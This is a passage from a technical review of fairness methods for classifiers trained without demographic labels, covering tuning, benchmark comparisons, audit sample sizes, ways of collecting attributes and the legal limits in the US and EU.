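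When the classifier and the guesses about who is a woman are learned together, training could reduce the measured gap by changing the guesses, without changing how the classifier treats anyone. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by letting the fairness penalty influence only the classifier.

The data are not always enough to estimate how often each group withholds its attribute. If the features predict group membership well, many people who withhold it will resemble members of the second group, and the method can infer that this group withholds it more often. If the features predict membership poorly, the estimated rates depend mostly on the developer's initial assumptions. The method also assumes that whether people withhold the attribute depends only on their group. If members who expect a rejection are the least willing to answer, those who do answer will have a higher approval rate than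 their group as a whole, and estimating a separate withholding rate for each group will not correct for this.

### Objections to guessing people's attributes

One objection to guessing people's race is that it overrides the choice of those who declined to state it. Some patients decline because they fear discrimination, and a file of guessed races could make that discrimination possible. A wrong guess can harm someone as much as a right one.

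This objection is stronger when a method needs a guess about each person. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues need only the share of each group at each proxy value, and soft assignments need only the values already on record and the table of error rates. Neither requires a new file that assigns a race to named individuals. The correction that Awasthi and colleagues studied is more intrusive because it uses the attribute in every decision. In the US, it may also count as disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because they belong to a protected class.

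Other critics object to the categories themselves. Wang and colleagues cite the argument that race is a social and institutional relationship, which a dataset column misrepresents, and note that the categories for gender and sexual orientation are also contested. Their methods assume that someone has already defined the true groups correctly. Soft assignments can account for a person recorded in the wrong category, but not for someone whom no category describes.

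Shah and colleagues warn that proxies can also perpetuate bias. A proxy based on neighbourhoods works best for members of a minority who live among others of the same group and worst for those who live elsewhere. If those who live elsewhere are treated differently, an audit that relies on the most likely guess will largely miss it. The bounds include that possibility, but they may be too wide to support any action.

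## Tuning, comparing and verifying models with few or no attribute labels

Every method described so far has settings that the developer must choose, such as the minimum group size in Blind Pareto Fairness, the adversary's capacity in ARL, and when to stop training in both. Developers usually choose settings by training several versions of a model and comparing them on a validation set of records held back from training. Without attribute labels, they cannot compare the versions on the loss of the worst-served group, which is the loss they want to reduce.

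### How much depends on the settings

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* tunes the same methods twice. It first chooses settings by accuracy on whichever outcome the model predicts worse, which requires no group labels. It then chooses settings by worst-group accuracy, using group labels only in the validation set.

Two of their datasets contain hospital records: GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, and MIMIC-IV, from intensive care. The methods included conditional value at risk, in which the adversary must choose a group of at least a minimum size. Another method, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains again on data in which the people it misclassified are repeated many times. Automatic Feature Reweighting retrains only a network's last layer, giving more weight to people whose correct label received a low probability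 from the ordinary model. The table shows accuracy for the worst group.

| Method | GRACE: no labels | GRACE: labels for tuning | MIMIC-IV: no labels | MIMIC-IV: labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Conditional value at risk | 88.7% | 88.9% | 38.3% | 76.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.2% | 90.2% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 52.7% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% |

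On MIMIC-IV, conditional value at risk did 34 points worse than average-loss training when attribute labels were unavailable, but 4 points better when they were available. On GRACE, labels greatly improved two of the three methods, but all three still did worse than average-loss training.

Many published results depend on such labels. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) marks which of the methods it compares use group labels. Only average-loss training and SELF use none. Researchers often describe Just Train Twice as needing no group information, but it uses group labels to choose its settings, though not to train. Four other methods, including the paper's own, also use validation labels to set weights or train part of the model.

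Just Train Twice is usually quoted as reaching 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 86.7% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In these benchmarks, a group is a combination of attribute and outcome, such as blond men. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports 48.3% and 71.2% for the method when it is run without group labels. Part of the drop may come from differences between implementations. Results for SELF on CelebA also differ, with one paper reporting 83.9% and another 43.6%, although both list it as using no labels.

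### Choosing settings without seeing the groups

Lahoti and colleagues chose ARL's settings by overall AUC. This is a reasonable start, because models that are more accurate overall tend to be more accurate for the worst group too. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) found a median correlation of 0.87 between overall and worst-group accuracy across datasets and types of model. But that figure covers poor settings as well as good ones, so it is weaker evidence about a choice between two good models.

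*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) introduces Antigone, a method for inferring the missing group labels. Antigone trains an ordinary model, then treats the people in the validation set whom it classified correctly as the advantaged group and those it misclassified as the disadvantaged group. The developer uses these groups in place of real ones to tune a method such as ARL.

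As with wrong attribute records, random mixing makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. If a share α of the first inferred group really belongs to the disadvantaged group, and a share β of the second to the advantaged one, the measured gap in acceptance rates is

(1 − α − β) × the real gap.

If the factor is the same for every model compared, the model with the smallest measured gap also has the smallest real gap. The distance between the two groups' average features shrinks by the same factor. Antigone therefore trains several ordinary models and uses the one whose correctly and incorrectly classified people differ most in their average features.

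In practice the mixing is not random, because a model's errors depend on people's features, and Veldanda and colleagues claim no guarantee. They tuned ARL on the Adult income data in three ways, each time requiring overall validation accuracy within a narrow range. The table shows test accuracy for the worst combination of protected attribute and outcome. Training to minimize average loss gave 53.4%.

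| Required overall accuracy | ARL tuned on overall accuracy | ARL tuned on inferred groups | ARL tuned on true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% to 85% | 55.1% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| 84% to 84.5% | 55.7% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| 83.5% to 84% | 53.7% | 62.2% | 66.6% |
| 83% to 83.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 66.8% |

When tuned on overall accuracy, ARL was at most 2.3 points better than average-loss training. Tuning it on inferred groups achieved between 58% and 93% of the further gain from tuning on true labels, and lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. The comparison omits average-loss training tuned on the inferred groups, so it does not show how much of the gain requires an adversary.

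Inferred groups worked less well on CelebA, where Veldanda and colleagues used them to tune Just Train Twice. Tuning on true labels raised the worst group's accuracy steadily from 62.1% to 78.6% as the researchers allowed lower overall accuracy. Tuning on inferred groups raised it to 68.1% before it fell back to 63%. The inferred labels identified blond men badly, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.35 out of 1. Antigone also handles only two groups, so it cannot distinguish between several badly served minorities.

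### Tuning on a small labelled sample

The alternative is to collect labels for a few people. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) uses group labels for 3% to 15% of the validation data and none for the training data. A second model estimates how likely each training record is to belong to each group, and the learner minimises the worst group's loss under those estimates. To lower the worst group's loss in the labelled sample, an outer loop adjusts the estimates, the learner's internal features and a setting that controls how unequal the group weights may be.

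| Dataset | Validation data with group labels | Average-loss training: worst group | Best competing method: worst group | Shen and colleagues: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 5% | 1.6% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| CelebA | 15% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 3% | 36.8% | 54.2% | 68.2% |

The gains over average-loss training are large partly because the test data differ by design from the training data. For example, all the blond men in the CelebA test images wear glasses, while nobody in the training images does. The method also lowered overall accuracy, from 95.4% to 92.2% on CelebA and from 91.3% to 83.6% on CivilComments. A simpler version that fixed the weight setting in advance reached worst-group accuracies of 67.8%, 69.8% and 66.2%, so learning that setting accounts for only a small part of the gain.

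A 15% sample can still contain very few people from a rare group. If a validation set has 20,000 records and the group makes up 1% of them, the labelled sample contains 30 members. Shen and colleagues split the sample in two, which would leave 15 for choosing the model. An accuracy near 77% measured on 15 people has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Their theoretical bound also depends on the size of the smallest group in the labelled data, so labels for rare groups are the most valuable.

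Qiao and colleagues use half of their labelled records to set weights on unlabelled training examples and the other half to select the final model, because using the same records for both would cause overfitting. When they randomly changed up to 40% of the recorded outcomes in the reweighted data, the worst group's accuracy fell only slightly, because the method gave almost no weight to minority records with false outcomes. ARL lacks this protection because it has no clean sample for checking suspicious records.

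Labels for one attribute may not help with others. In another test, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* used group labels for only one identity mentioned in CivilComments but scored the models on all of them. With "Black" as the known identity, Automatic Feature Reweighting was 38.1% accurate for the worst group, compared with 48.0% for average-loss training. Minimax training on the known groups reached 66.7%, but this fell to 62.9% when the known identity was "LGBTQ".

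### Whether the adversary earns its place

An adversary makes training slower and harder to tune, so a developer should first check whether a good ordinary model performs as well. Gardner and colleagues trained more than 340,000 versions of 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets. The models included tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and minimise average loss, and several forms of DRO. Two binary attributes, usually race and sex, divided each dataset into four groups.

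Tree ensembles matched or beat the robust and fairness-enhancing methods for the worst group on nearly every dataset. Other methods did better on Adult and on Communities and Crime, but the differences could be due to chance. Trees also needed less computing time. On the largest dataset, training about 12,000 versions of XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, took one day on an ordinary processor, while training 3,250 versions of DRO took 58 days of graphics-processor time.

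The DRO models did particularly badly when the researchers selected them by the models' own measure, the loss on the worst-off share of people. Models with a low worst-case loss sometimes had poor accuracy for real groups. For tree ensembles, both selection methods gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy.

The study did not test ARL or Blind Pareto Fairness, and all the models could use the protected attributes as inputs. All the DRO models were neural networks, so the trees' advantage may come from the model type rather than from the choice between average and worst-case loss.

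SPECTRE, which Barrainkua and colleagues published in February 2026, calculates hundreds of summaries for each person and lets the adversary choose any population in which the average of each summary stays close to its value in the training data. A size floor instead limits how much weight the adversary can give each person.

Each summary is the cosine or sine of a random weighted sum of a person's features, recorded separately for each outcome. One setting, σ, controls how quickly these waves rise and fall as the features change. Slow waves capture broad patterns, and fast ones capture fine detail and noise. The average of summary j may move by at most

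λ₀ × √(v_j / N),

where v_j is the summary's variance, N is the number of people and λ₀ is a second setting.

Suppose that, among 10,000 people, a summary has an average of 0.200 and a variance of 0.5. With λ₀ = 0.3, the adversary must keep the average between 0.198 and 0.202. If it gave a hundredth of the total weight to one outlier whose value is 1, the average would rise to 0.208. It would have to change many other people's weights to compensate, so it cannot build a worst case from just a few outliers. SPECTRE also minimises the number of errors instead of cross-entropy, so a very confident mistake counts no more than any other.

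With some group labels, Barrainkua and colleagues can also calculate an upper limit on each group's error. The limit is valid if the real population is one that the adversary could have chosen. But √(v_j / N) is the standard error of an average, so at λ₀ = 0.3 the real average of any one summary falls within the permitted range only about 24% of the time, and all of them would rarely do so at once. The limit is therefore useful for seeing how sensitive a group's error is to changes in the population, but it doesn't guarantee that the real error is below it.

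SPECTRE was tested on 2018 census survey data from 20 randomly chosen US states, with groups defined by race or by race and sex. The tasks were to predict employment and whether income exceeded $50,000. SPECTRE's settings were chosen without group labels, using overall accuracy, accuracy on the worse-predicted outcome, or both. Its accuracy for the worst group was the highest on average and varied least between states, even compared with minimax methods that used everyone's group label. Its overall accuracy was usually one to four points below XGBoost's.

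The table shows accuracy for the worst racial group in seven states, with SPECTRE tuned on overall accuracy.

| State and task | People in the smallest group | Logistic regression | XGBoost | ARL | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, employment | 21 | 61.0% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 64.5% |
| Oregon, employment | 21 | 67.8% | 63.2% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Connecticut, employment | 8 | 41.2% | 58.0% | 35.0% | 62.7% |
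| Montana, income | 3 | 51.0% | 15.2% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Vermont, income | 2 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 32.4% | 67.1% |
| Louisiana, employment | 1 | 41.9% | 46.6% | 31.7% | 66.1% |
| Rhode Island, income | 1 | 61.9% | 59.1% | 66.3% | 73.3% |

SPECTRE's largest gains over XGBoost are in states whose smallest group has one to three people. In Montana, XGBoost's worst-group score averages 15.2%, with a standard deviation of 30.4 points. Scores of 0% in four fifths of the test splits and 76% in the rest would produce these figures, and a score of 0% can mean the model misjudged one person. In the two states where the smallest group has 21 people, SPECTRE was 1.1 points worse than XGBoost in one and 6.7 points better in the other.

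Even if a model served every group equally well, the lowest score among several small groups would look bad. With eight groups of ten people and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the lowest measured accuracy would average 61%.

Barrainkua and colleagues found that SPECTRE's advantage over logistic regression and XGBoost was statistically significant across all the census tasks. Neither ARL (p = 0.76) nor SURE differed significantly from logistic regression in its results for the worst group. Blind Pareto Fairness did significantly worse than logistic regression, even though the authors reported its results at the size floor that gave the best accuracy for the worst group. DRO did worse still, with an overall accuracy near 50% in most of these states.

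SPECTRE's wave summaries alone do not seem to explain its advantage. On simulated data, logistic regression, DRO and ARL improved little for the worst group when they received the same summaries as inputs. On COMPAS, SPECTRE did not beat logistic regression for the worst racial group. Its underlying classifier predicted poorly for most racial groups even when trained on one group alone, which also suggests that predictions on COMPAS have little room to improve.

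Other 2026 results from outside census data give mixed support for using the adversary. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, conditional value at risk was tuned without group labels and beat average-loss training for the worst group on three of seven datasets of images, text and hospital records. On GRACE, 13 of 15 alternatives did worse than average-loss training.

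The paper's own method was one of the two exceptions, although its lead of 0.9 points is within the variation between runs. It finds a few directions in the network's internal features along which low-confidence answers concentrate, and corrects the model only along those. On CelebA it raised the worst group's accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8% without lowering overall accuracy. A version that could change the whole last layer did worse on all five datasets where the researchers tried it, which supports limiting the complexity of the correction.

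### How many people a check requires

To measure a model's accuracy p for a particular group to within d at 95% confidence, an auditor needs a sample with about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

members. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of three percentage points, this is 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample has to include about 34,000 people to contain that many members. A margin of one point would require nine times as many.

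Some measurements need more people. A true-positive rate is calculated only from members with a positive outcome. If a quarter of the group has one, measuring a rate of 80% to within three points takes about 2,700 members, or 137,000 randomly chosen people. An auditor who checks eight groups and wants 95% confidence that all eight margins hold at once needs about 1,330 members of each.

Sampling more heavily where the group is common reduces the number of people an auditor needs to sample, but the reduction can be modest when many members live elsewhere. Suppose half of the group lives in districts where it makes up 20% of residents, and the other half is spread thinly elsewhere. An auditor who sampled only those districts would need about 3,400 people but would learn nothing about members elsewhere. The smallest sample that covers both halves with the same precision is about 24,500 people,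 28% fewer than if the auditor sampled all districts at the same rate.

### Ways to obtain attribute labels

The simplest way to get attribute labels is a voluntary survey. If 30% of people answer, getting 34,000 answers takes about 114,000 invitations. Sending more invitations will not help if the people who answer differ from those who do not. For example, if the model is 85% accurate for group members who answer and 75% accurate for the rest, its accuracy for the whole group is 78%, but the survey estimate is 85%. The auditor can partly check for such differences by comparing people who answered with those who did not on recorded features and outcomes.

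A trusted third party can hold the attribute so that the developer never sees it. The developer sends predictions and outcomes under coded identifiers, and the third party returns only the error rate for each group. A data breach could still expose everyone's attribute, and repeated reports can reveal an individual's group. If a group's error rate is 10 out of 25 in one report and 11 out of 26 in the next, and only one person joined the data between reports, the developer learns that person's group. The third party can reduce this risk by withholding results for small groups or adding a little random noise.

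With encrypted computation, no single organisation has to hold the attribute. In one simple form, each person takes 1 if they belong to a group or 0 if they don't, and splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. A member might send 734 to the developer and −733 to an auditor. Neither organisation can work out the answer from its number alone. Each organisation adds up its numbers for the people the model misjudged, and adding the two totals gives the number of group members it misjudged. Doing the same for everyone gives the size of the group. But if the two organisations share their lists, they can recover everyone's answer. Encryption also can't detect false answers or show that the predictions came from the model in use.

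The law limits all of these options. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders must ask for some of this information for official monitoring. Other lenders may ask for it as part of a self-test, a check of their own compliance, but they must explain that answering is optional and that they may not discriminate because of an answer or a refusal. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to amend the regulation, partly to remove liability for practices that unintentionally harm a group, so a lender should check the text in force before starting a survey.

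Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They also must not pass the data to other parties, which could complicate work with an outside auditor. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. Providers may need to check whether and in what form that change applies to them.

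### What to report

A report on a model trained or audited against worst-case groups should state:

- which candidate groups the adversary could choose, including whether it used the outcome y as well as the features x, and how complex its rules could be;
- the size floor and the estimated critical size, or, for a method such as ARL that has no floor, how the weights were distributed after training;
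- which data and which measure the developer used to choose the settings and the stopping point, and how many people in those data had attribute labels;
- how well a predictor with the adversary's inputs and form could find each group of concern, with its AUC, precision and recall, and the group's share of the extra weight;
- the measured results for each group of concern on people not used for training or tuning, with the number of members, the margin of error, the source of the labels and the response rate, next to the results of a well-tuned tree ensemble or other ordinary model on the same people.
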